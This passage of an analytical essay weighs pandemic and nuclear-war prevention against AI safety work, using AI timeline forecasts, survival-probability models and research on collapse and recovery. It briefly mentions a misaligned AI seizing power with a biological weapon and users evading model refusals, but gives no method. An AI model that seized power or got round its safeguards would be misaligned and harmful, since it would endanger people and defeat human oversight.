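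This discount doesn't apply to a reduction in this year's risk. If diplomats defuse a crisis that had a 1% chance of ending humanity, they add about one percentage point to the chance of reaching the transition, whether it comes in three years or fifty. The table compares such a one-off action with a programme that would otherwise last fifty years, using *q* = 0.5 in every case.

| V_A/V_0 | One-off, this year | Lasting, T = 3 | Lasting, T = 10 | Lasting, T = 24 |
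| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 3 | 10 | 24 |

Lasting programmes can still be good investments when the transition is near. A lasting programme is a series of one-year reductions in risk, and those that come before the transition keep their full value. Whether the programme loses value per dollar depends on when the money is spent. A team that tests sewage for new pathogens costs roughly the same every year. If the transition comes after ten years, its funders have paid for ten years and had ten years of protection, so the value per dollar has changed by qV_A/V_0 with no loss from the window. The discount applies to upfront spending whose benefits arrive over decades, such as a new laboratory building or a long course of basic research.

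Delay makes the break-even ratio harder to meet. If a programme takes five of the ten years to set up, the ratio in the example rises from 10 to 20.

The formula also assumes that the annual risk stays the same. If AI helps people make pathogens before it becomes superintelligent, a short window may be unusually dangerous. Ten years at 2% a year carry an 18% risk, not far below the 22% for fifty years at 0.5%.

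Using *T*/*L* also assumes that nothing done about other risks matters after the transition to superintelligence. That is probably too strong. People who campaigned for democracy or against slavery before the Industrial Revolution also changed the world that came after it, and they could have predicted some of this. A treaty or an international institution might likewise outlast the arrival of superintelligence. If such work still does some good afterwards, *T*/*L* overstates the loss.

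### How long the window might be

Forecasters usually predict milestones on the way to superintelligence rather than superintelligence itself. They define these milestones in different ways, and their dates range from next year to the second half of the century.

Some of the shortest estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts of AI progress. In August 2026 its members were forecasting when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. For his simplest forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the speed gain was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them twenty times as fast. The gain over normal speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which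 takes a little more than four doublings, or about 21 months, and points to the spring of 2028. He also compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario the group had published earlier. If events moved at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

Brendan Halstead was more cautious. His results from the group's model felt too confident to him, so he lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. All the August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so they don't predict what will happen if governments intervene.

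By November the group had changed its forecasts considerably. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

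These estimates change a lot, even though long-term plans might depend on them. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

Others who looked at the same evidence were less sure. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also said that a plan is bad if it depends on the crucial events coming after 2027, and equally bad if it has no fallback in case they do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that forecasts of short timelines rest on benchmarks that exaggerate what AI can do. He pointed to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier than in benchmarks and AI handles much shorter tasks than the forecasts suggest.

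The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its panel answered in April and May 2026, before the METR estimate. The panel forecast artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, was 2047.

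There is some reason to think these dates are too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over eighteen months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies overestimated it a little. These errors make it harder to rely on a long window, though eighteen months of them don't show that a forecast for 2050 is wrong by decades.

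The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as who answers it. In the AI Impacts survey that Portfolio describes, researchers gave a 50% chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098. Those who ran the survey could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

With a spread this wide, a planner should average *T* × *q* over the possible dates instead of planning for the most likely one, because the net factor is proportional to that product as long as *T* is shorter than *L*. Suppose that the transition is equally likely to come in three years with *q* = 0.3 or in forty years with *q* = 0.6, since a later transition leaves more time to work on alignment. For a fifty-year programme, the break-even ratio would be 56 if the window were known to be three years and 2 if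 it were known to be forty. With even odds it is 4, and about 96% of the programme's expected benefit comes from the long window. Someone who pays up front for lasting protection is in effect betting that superintelligence will take longer than the AI Futures Project expects, and can reasonably make that bet without thinking it more likely than not.

A deliberate slowdown in AI development would also make reducing other risks more valuable. Lifland and colleagues call for pausing frontier AI development, or at least slowing it substantially. If that lengthened the window from three years to ten and raised *q* from 0.3 to 0.6, a lasting programme would become almost seven times as valuable. Humanity would also be exposed to the other dangers for seven more years, so people who want a slowdown have a reason to want more work on preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

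### Compared with AI safety work

None of this shows that preventing pandemics is better than making AI safe. With V_M and V_E at zero, the expected value of the future is *s* × *q* × V_A. A percentage point of *s* is worth 0.01 × qV_A, and a percentage point of *q* is worth 0.01 × sV_A. Both are proportional to V_A, so if the future with aligned AI turns out to be a hundred times as good as people thought, both kinds of work become a hundred times as valuable and their ranking stays the same.

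Suppose *s* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.5. A point of *q* is then worth 1.9 times as much as a point of *s*. AI safety also has more room for improvement. Eliminating every pre-transition risk would raise the chance of getting aligned AI from 47.5% to 50%, while solving alignment completely would raise it to 95%. But a donor can only make small changes, so the choice depends on how much a point of each costs. Work on pandemics is the better use of money if a point of *s* costs less than about half as much as a point of *q*. Cotra's advice to consider biosecurity even though AI poses the greater danger is consistent with this.

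Clatterbuck and her colleagues see side benefits for AI in biosecurity, which can be counted in the same way. For example, a programme that raises *s* by one point and *q* by a fifth of a point is worth 38% more than its effect on survival alone.

The ranking depends on V_M, the value of a misaligned future. A point of *q* replaces a misaligned future with an aligned one, so in general it is worth 0.01 × s(V_A − V_M). If a misaligned future would be half as bad as an aligned one would be good, a point of *q* is worth 5.7 times as much as a point of *s*. If a misaligned future would still have half the value of an aligned one, the order reverses and a point of *s* is worth about 1.6 times as much as a point of *q*. People who think misaligned AI would be worse than extinction therefore have the strongest reason to put AI safety first, while those who think it would still leave much of the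 future's value have reason to favour survival.

People can also work on a third factor, V_A itself. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, approximates the expected value of the future as Surviving × Flourishing. Surviving is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. These catastrophes include permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, according to Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*. Surviving therefore covers *s* and much of what *q* covers, and Flourishing is close to V_A.

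*Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* quotes a calculation that assumes an 80% chance of survival and, if humanity survives, a future worth 10% of the best it could feasibly achieve. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 2% of that best value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

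When factors are multiplied together, a 1% proportional increase in any one of them raises the product by 1%, so the factor furthest below its maximum has the most room to improve. For many people who accept the survival argument, *s* is the factor closest to its maximum. But people know some ways to improve survival, such as stockpiling masks, while MacAskill concedes that it is far less clear how to improve Flourishing and calls this the strongest argument against his view.

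### Do people reason well about products?

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) tested whether people can handle this kind of problem. They asked Americans on an online research platform to imagine directing an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. Participants had to divide $100 million among three independent threats to minimise the chance that any disaster would happen. For each threat, they saw the probability of disaster and how much that probability would fall if the threat got the whole budget.

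The best way to split the budget depends on the chance of surviving each threat, divided by how much spending the whole budget on that threat would raise the chance. The money goes first to the threat with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and once it equals the next lowest, the two threats share the money so that their ratios stay equal.

Suppose that humanity has a 40% chance of surviving one threat and a 50% chance of surviving another, and that spending the whole budget on either would raise its survival chance by 20 percentage points. The ratios of survival chance to possible gain are 2 and 2.5. The best plan spends three quarters of the money on the more dangerous threat, which raises each chance to 55% and the chance of surviving both to 30.25%. An even split raises the individual chances to 50% and 60%, and the chance of surviving both to 30%.

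The effect can be much stronger. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%. The five-point gain results in a 3.6% chance of surviving both, compared with 3.2% for the forty-point gain.

Across two experiments with 2,072 participants, people divided the money more evenly than they should have. They gave more to threats where money would achieve more, but too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues then described the same problems in terms of survival instead of disaster, and told some participants the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each chance of survival. Neither change improved the choices. The extra number may have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed an attention check, compared with about a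 third of the others.

The researchers suggest giving decision-makers complete budgets to choose from, each with its estimated effect on total risk, so nobody has to do the multiplication. They note that they tested laypeople rather than policymakers, and that in their task each extra dollar did as much good as the last, which is rarely true in practice.

When Elga presented the study on a forum, a reader objected that the example problem was very unrealistic. Its three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, so humanity started with less than a one in a thousand chance of surviving them all. If every risk is 10% or less, the reader argued, a planner can add up the reductions and spend the money wherever a dollar removes the most risk. Elga agreed that the difference is modest in such cases. Raising the chance of surviving a threat by one percentage point does about 10% more good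 if that chance starts at 90% rather than 99%, and about 24% more good if it starts at 80% rather than 99%.

Ord's estimates for pandemics and nuclear war fall well within that range, so someone choosing between them can treat the risks as additive, but this may not hold for AI. If *s* is 0.95 and *q* is only 0.1, a point of *q* is worth 9.5 times as much as a point of *s*, and a planner who valued them equally would badly undervalue AI safety. Even then, work on pandemics would be the better choice if a point of *q* cost more than 9.5 times as much as a point of *s*.

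## Would a pandemic or a nuclear war keep humanity from reaching aligned AI?

The calculations so far treat a catastrophe before the transition as final: either humanity gets to superintelligence or it never does. Most pandemics and nuclear wars would be less final than that. They could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave billions alive, and the survivors or their descendants might build superintelligence later. The possible outcomes differ a great deal:

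- *Extinction.* Nobody is left, or too few people to repopulate the Earth.
- *Collapse without recovery.* People survive, but their descendants never regain an industrial civilisation.
- *Collapse with recovery.* Government, power and industrial farming fail worldwide, and people rebuild them over centuries or millennia.
- *A severe setback.* Very many people die, but enough of the world keeps working for AI development to resume within years or decades.

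Only extinction and collapse without recovery rule out aligned AI for good, so the multiplier applies in full only to them.

### The share of the future that a catastrophe forfeits

Let *c* be the probability that civilisation recovers from a catastrophe and then reaches the transition, and let *q′* be the probability that the AI is aligned when it does. Suppose, as before, that only a future with aligned AI has long-term value. Without the catastrophe, the expected value of the future is qV_A. After it, the value is c·q′·V_A. The catastrophe therefore forfeits this share of the long-term value:

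share forfeited = 1 − c·q′/q

Extinction and permanent collapse have a *c* of zero, so the share forfeited is 100%. If civilisation has a 90% chance of recovering and reaching the transition, and alignment is then as likely as before, the share is 10%. If alignment is only 80% as likely as before, the share rises to 28%, because *c* is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

In the earlier example, aligned AI was worth 100 units and *q* was one half, so removing one percentage point of extinction risk was worth 0.5 units. Removing one percentage point of risk of a recoverable collapse is worth 0.05 units if *q′* equals *q*, and 0.14 units if *q′* is a fifth lower than *q*. Neither of these two figures includes the deaths the collapse would cause.

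### How likely is extinction?

Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war run to 2120 and cover permanent collapse as well as extinction.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered a narrower question. They made forecasts alone, argued about them in teams and then revised them. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* defines extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left, and a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. Rose Hadshar, who compared the tournament's forecasts with Ord's, cautions that his definition is strictly broader and his period twenty years longer.

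Cotra didn't say what period her 1–3% estimate for biology covers, but because it allows for short AI timelines, it may mostly apply to the years before the transition.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Both, over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 2020–2120 | 3.3% (engineered only) | 0.1% | 0.35% |
| Tournament experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2022–2100 | 1.01% | 0.55% | 0.20% |
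| Tournament superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2022–2100 | 0.012% | 0.074% | 0.011% |
| Cotra | Existential catastrophe | Not stated | 1–3% | Not given | Not convertible |

The last column assumes that the risk is the same every year, but the tournament's forecasters expected most of the nuclear risk to come later in the century. The median expert on nuclear weapons put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.02% by 2030, 0.12% by 2050 and 0.55% by 2100. These forecasts imply a risk of about 0.04% over the ten years from late 2026, compared with 0.07% at a constant rate. For superforecasters, the same correction reduces the ten-year nuclear risk by about two thirds.

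These risks are small, which limits how much removing them can raise the chance of aligned AI. If *q* is one half, removing all the risk in the last column would raise that chance by 0.17 percentage points on Ord's figures and by about 0.005 points on the superforecasters'. A large V_A can still make these gains very valuable, but someone who accepts the superforecasters' figures needs the work to be more than thirty times cheaper per unit of risk removed than someone who accepts Ord's.

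It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Bridget Williams, who reported on the tournament's biological forecasts, notes that superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions. Only seven biological experts answered the final survey on extinction from pathogens. The organisers had recruited some experts through groups that work on existential risk, so those experts were probably more worried than most specialists. For these forecasts, the organisers asked only for numbers, without debate, because they feared that discussing how a pathogen could kill everyone might give someone ideas for doing it.

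The experts and superforecasters disagree most about extinction, the outcome that matters most here. The median expert saw a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster saw a 4% chance. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) uses the tournament to estimate how much new biotechnology adds to the risk each year. By its estimates, the experts expected about 20 times as many deaths as the superforecasters and about 140 times the risk of extinction. Williams found the two groups fairly close on particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons. She suggests that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen, or that one group never connected its overall estimate with its estimates for particular routes.

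Some people doubt that there is any biological extinction risk. One person who replied to Cotra had struggled to get anyone to name a concrete danger, and found the answers they did get implausible. Another pointed to mirror life, synthetic organisms built from mirror images of natural life's molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise these organisms.

The dispute over nuclear war is mostly about its aftermath. Experts put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, twice the superforecasters' 4%, but their probability of extinction was more than seven times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the groups may differ mainly over nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global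 war would. Several pointed out that the bombs would fall mostly in the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody has a reason to target remote Pacific islands.

*Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* puts the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war far lower than the superforecasters do, at about 6 in a trillion. Part of the calculation multiplies a 1.31% annual chance of a nuclear detonation in war by a 4.22% chance that food production then falls short worldwide, and by a one in a million chance that such a shortfall ends in extinction. The essay then averages the result with an even lower figure based on the death tolls of past wars. The one in a million figure is a judgement about something that has never happened, and changing it to one in a thousand would make that part of the estimate a thousand times higher. The essay concedes that such a low result should make readers suspicious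 of the model, but still argues from history that extinction by war is astronomically unlikely.

### Would the survivors rebuild?

The most detailed work on survival after a collapse is Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020). She puts the minimum population needed to repopulate the Earth at 100 to 1,000 people, provided there are enough of each sex. Even a smaller population would not be certain to die out. Today's roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

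She thinks extinction within a generation would be exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died but roads, power lines and the climate stayed intact. She thinks it would be very unlikely if 90% died in a war that also wrecked infrastructure and caused a nuclear winter. If 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people in a damaged and colder world, she still thinks it would be fairly unlikely. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not at between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

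Rodriguez's reasoning depends on survivors being scattered. Suppose that 8 million people are left in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 45%, but that requires believing that a community the size of a small city would almost certainly die out. Rodriguez acknowledges that the calculation understates the danger if the groups' fates are linked. A long nuclear winter or a pathogen that persists in wild animals could threaten all of them at once.

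Survivors could also live on food and goods left behind while they learned to farm. They might struggle to learn, since well-equipped European explorers, lacking local knowledge, starved in places where local people lived comfortably. But Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers who already know how to feed themselves.

*c* depends on whether people survive and whether their descendants industrialise again. Rodriguez considered the second question in a rough draft published in 2022, which she warned was probably wrong in parts. Farming arose independently in several regions once the climate settled after the last ice age, so she expects people to reinvent it if they lose it. Whether they would industrialise again is harder to judge because the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think Rome or Song-dynasty China came close, which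 would make it less of a fluke. Others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages, colonies and a culture of invention.

People rebuilding civilization would find fewer accessible natural resources, but they would have books, scrap metal and machines to copy. Rodriguez guessed that they would recover 3 to 90 times faster than humanity first developed, which means 100 to 3,700 years in the better case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the worse one. She put the chance of recovery at 97% to 99.99%.

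That range covers only the chance that a natural disaster wipes people out before they finish rebuilding, with the risk of such a disaster set at one in 870,000 per year. It leaves out the possibility that they have enough time to rebuild but never do. By 2022 Rodriguez thought such permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than she had before, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

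Even a perfect recovery would not bring *c* to 1. A civilisation that regains modern technology also regains nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer pathogens, and it has to survive them until its own transition. If it has a 97% chance of recovering and then spends three centuries at Ord's combined risk of 3.4% per century, *c* is about 0.87.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023) is much more pessimistic about recovery. It estimates that about 36% of the catastrophes that AI makes worse without escaping human control, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would be unrecoverable. Permanent dystopias count among these catastrophes, which partly explains the difference, but the essay also assumes a minimum of 20% in every scenario, with little evidence.

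### Disasters that humanity survives

Nuclear wars that humanity survives may account for more of the expected long-term loss than those that kill everyone, because they are so much more likely. The superforecasters' median estimates are 4% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 0.074% for extinction from one, a ratio of 54 to 1. If the average survivable catastrophe reduces long-term value by 10%, the expected loss from such catastrophes equals that from a 0.39% risk of extinction, about five times the superforecasters' estimate. Survivable catastrophes would account for more of the expected loss than extinction if they reduced long-term value by more than about 2% on average. With the nuclear experts' estimates, the threshold is about 7%.

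A pandemic or a nuclear war might not cause so large a loss. A war that killed one person in ten would be the worst event in recorded history, but it might leave whole continents with working industry. Then *c* would be close to 1, and nearly all the long-term effect would come from *q′*.

There are also known ways to reduce the danger. In a survey reported in Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, experts estimated that reviews in nuclear-armed states to find and fix the risks of an accidental launch would cut the likelihood of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%. Superforecasters estimated 10%.

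### Would a damaged world handle AI better or worse?

The pessimistic case is that the survivors of a nuclear war would be less likely to build aligned AI. Countries that had fought a nuclear war would probably be even more inclined to race each other to build AI than countries that had only just avoided one. Alignment researchers might be dead or busy with more urgent work. In an interview quoted in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, MacAskill said it was quite plausible that a nuclear war would affect the very long term most by changing which values the recovering civilisation held and whether liberal democracies or dictatorships developed advanced AI.

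MacAskill's concern is partly about V_A. An AI that serves a dictator is aligned in the sense used here, but the future it produces could be far worse. If *c* is 0.9 and the catastrophe lowers both *q* and V_A by a fifth, the share lost is 42%, compared with 28% if only *q* falls.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* gives rough numbers for the effect of rivalry on *q*. If AI progress is slow and one system dominates, the essay puts the chance that the AI is aligned at 50% under mild competition and 40% under intense competition, a ratio of 0.8. Its other scenarios give ratios between 0.67 and 0.86. These numbers are guesses and apply only to futures in which an AI-related catastrophe happens, so they only weakly support a *q′* of 0.8*q*.

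On an optimistic view, survivors of one technological disaster would be more careful about the next. A war that destroyed chip factories could also slow AI development for decades while safety research continued. After a full collapse, people might inherit books about alignment long before they had computers that could run AI.

Recent experience gives little support to the idea that disasters teach caution. In a discussion of AI and biological risk, one commenter argued that the United States is less prepared for a pandemic than it was before COVID-19, because the public has lost trust in health authorities and governments have cut their budgets. COVID-19 is only one case, though, and a much deadlier pandemic might have left the country better prepared.

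If *q′* is far enough above *q*, the formula gives a negative number, which means the catastrophe would improve humanity's long-term prospects. With *c* at 0.9, this happens when *q′* is more than about 1.11 times *q*. The result depends heavily on how likely alignment was beforehand. If *q* is 90%, even certain alignment afterwards would only reduce the share forfeited to zero. If *q* is 10%, a rise to 20% would reduce it to minus 80%. So people who think alignment is currently very unlikely can't be sure that a recoverable catastrophe would be bad for the long term, although they can still be sure that extinction would be, because it would end any chance of reaching alignment.

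That uncertainty is no reason to be indifferent to such a war. A war that met the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity would kill more than 800 million people, and those deaths matter on any view of the long term. We can only speculate about whether it would make later generations wiser about AI.

### Does AI make pandemics more dangerous first?

People who want to speed up AI sometimes argue that humanity needs superintelligence soon, before something else, most likely an engineered plague, kills everyone. In *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, Michael Dickens (2026) replies that AI will increase the risk of such a plague before it can remove it.

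Dickens believes that nobody in 2026 could make a pathogen that kills everyone, because biology has not advanced far enough, but AI speeds up biology. Developers can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find ways around the refusals, and at least one competitor will probably have weaker safeguards. Dickens considers both of these problems minor. He thinks the fatal problem is that AI advances knowledge in general, and he sees no way to advance biology while keeping everyone ignorant of the parts that a weapon requires. If humanity would otherwise learn to make such a pathogen within a century, and AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, humanity will learn to make it by 2036.

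He claims that with AI, the risk per year would be higher and governments would have less time to notice each danger and respond. He doesn't claim that 2036 with AI would be more dangerous than 2126 without it.

He also thinks that AI could end the danger only by controlling what everyone does with biology. If he is right, the biological risk would be lowest with very little time between AI that speeds up research and AI that controls everything, but that would also leave the least time to solve alignment. A shorter window would therefore raise *s*, the chance of surviving until the transition, but lower *q*, the chance that the transition goes well.

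Several commenters on the essay were unconvinced. One said that it assumes AI will speed up biology but not the means of managing biology, and pointed to computer security, where defenders who get a powerful model first can use it to find and fix weaknesses. Another agreed about computers but thought nobody knows whether defence would win in biology, where defenders would have to protect nearly every living thing on Earth. The same commenter guessed that a state with about $100 million could have made a world-ending pathogen decades ago, and that none did because no state wanted one. If so, the main danger is that AI would let small groups make one, since some, like the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, have wanted to end the world.

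Researchers have some direct evidence on whether AI helps people without training. Clancy describes a 2023 working paper in which Soice and colleagues showed that chatbots could tutor someone trying to develop a biological weapon. Critics objected that the study didn't compare chatbots with an ordinary search engine. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in a laboratory, randomly assigning 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Their tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely,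 but the uncertainty was wide enough to include no benefit.

The trial is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models. It provides little evidence about later models or about what AI does for trained scientists, and it doesn't test Dickens's main claim, which is about the pace of biology as a whole.

That claim changes how much risk a short window contains. The table of estimates assumed that risk accumulates steadily over time, so ten years carry about a tenth of Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics. If risk instead accumulates with scientific progress, and AI fits a century of progress into those ten years, the decade could carry nearly the whole 3.3%. This assumption is extreme because it leaves out faster defences, but under it a short window would no longer reduce the value of lasting programmes. Cotra's 1–3%, which probably allows for misuse of AI, fits this assumption better than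 the one in the table.

Defences that don't depend on knowing which pathogen is coming become more useful as new pathogens arrive faster. Cotra's examples include stockpiles of protective equipment, sterilisation technology and systems that detect unfamiliar pathogens early. She notes that these defences could also help against a misaligned AI that uses a biological weapon to seize power, in which case they would raise *q* as well as *s*.

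## Would aligned AI make the future secure?

The examples so far have made the demanding assumption that aligned AI cuts existential risk to 0.1% per century or less and keeps it there. If AI permanently halved the risk, from 20% per century to 10%, the value of the world in Thorstad's Simple Model would rise only from 4*v* to 9*v*. Alignment doesn't guarantee even this halving, because people could use aligned AI to fight each other, or fail to agree on the measures that would keep everyone safe.

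### Safety without AI

If humanity would become safe even without aligned AI, V_0 already includes that safety and aligned AI adds little. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that humanity would become safe this way. People usually think existential risk is high because new technologies are so destructive. Future technologies will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall has to explain how people will learn to manage these technologies.

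Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail and tests it by considering particular virtues. If all countries acted as one, each would care about everybody instead of only its own citizens. But this would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as important to China or India, which each have more than 15%. Governments could also become more patient, but voters would probably reject one that was much more patient than they are.

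An economic argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner. In his model, society divides its workers between making consumer goods and making safety. With *C* for consumption, *H* for safety, and δ, ε and β as constants,

existential risk = δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the best policy moves workers and research into safety. Under a range of assumptions, this drives risk towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but he objects that engineered pandemics and rogue AI come from technology, not consumption. He also objects that safety research can be dangerous, since a device that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each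 country would prefer to leave the cost to others.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at only one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence that controlled all life on Earth. Colonies around distant stars might get years of warning of a disaster elsewhere, but humanity probably won't have any for millennia.

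Thorstad doesn't extend these criticisms to AI. In a footnote he mentions Bostrom's idea that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. A reader complained that he had relegated the strongest argument to a footnote. Thorstad told another reader that if the ways of ending the time of perils without AI face problems, it becomes more important to be right about AI.

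His criticisms support the survival argument in one respect. If wisdom, growth and space won't make humanity safe, then V_0 is low, and an AI that could make humanity safe would add a great deal.

### How AI might do it

The researcher Carl Shulman, who cited Weitzman's result in a comment on *the discount rate is not zero*, thinks it quite likely that existential risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He names aligned AI in only one of his reasons, and another relies on AI police, but AI could bring about the developments behind the rest much sooner.

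Shulman expects cheap detectors, barriers and sterilising equipment to be everywhere to protect against pathogens. Detectors could pick up a new disease early, and filters and sterilising equipment could keep it from reaching people whatever its genetic code. These defences would work against both natural and engineered pandemics, provided that defenders can keep up with attackers who also have AI, and that people install the equipment before they need it. Bernard doesn't think present evidence can settle whether defenders will keep up.

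Technology could make a nuclear war easier to recover from, though it wouldn't prevent one. Shulman expects neutral countries to become able to withstand a nuclear winter, and local production to become so cheap that an economy could regrow from small supply chains. In the terms of the previous section, this raises *c*, the chance of recovering and reaching the transition. After the transition, it would lower the risk that a war ends civilisation for good. It wouldn't help people in the cities under attack, and it assumes that neutral countries already have the technology and stay out of the war.

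If defences can't keep up, someone has to stop attackers before they act. AI could monitor laboratories, synthetic DNA orders and computing centres far more closely than human inspectors can. That would address the threat from small groups that might one day be able to make a world-ending pathogen. Bernard warns that the necessary surveillance may be politically impossible, and he asks which freedoms people would have to give up.

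Monitoring also makes agreements between states easier to enforce. Countries keep dangerous weapons partly because they can't be sure their rivals have given theirs up. Shulman imagines AI police systems that enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. This would remove the danger of great-power war, but rival governments would first have to accept the same system and be convinced that it didn't secretly favor any of them. A country ahead in AI may see little reason to agree. Bernard thinks great-power war may be harder to eliminate than natural disasters, and that AI could make it harder still by speeding up arms races.

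Bostrom's single entity would have no rivals, so it could pay for safety without needing others to agree or worrying that they would leave the cost to it. It could also stop anyone from building a dangerous weapon. Thorstad's limit of twenty doesn't apply to it, because his calculation covers how much more a united world would care about extinction but leaves out how much more it could do. Bernard reports that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), think a dominant aligned AI would probably withstand misaligned ones, though Bernard calls these claims speculative. The future's security would then depend on who controls the entity and whether they can be trusted with it forever.

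AI might also speed up space settlement, but an engineered plague or a hostile AI could reach colonies near Earth as easily as the colonists had. Settlement would protect colonists from such threats only if the colonies were spread over great distances and didn't attack each other.

All these arrangements have to last. Human institutions drift because people die, forget and change their minds, whereas software can be copied exactly, stored in many places and checked against the original. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of values and run institutions that pursue them for millions of years or more. That would remove the danger of gradual drift, but it could preserve a dictator's values just as well.

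### How capable would the AI need to be?

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) questions one common reason for expecting AI that could do all this. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. But he denies that there is good evidence that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate for a long period, until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models of such growth, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

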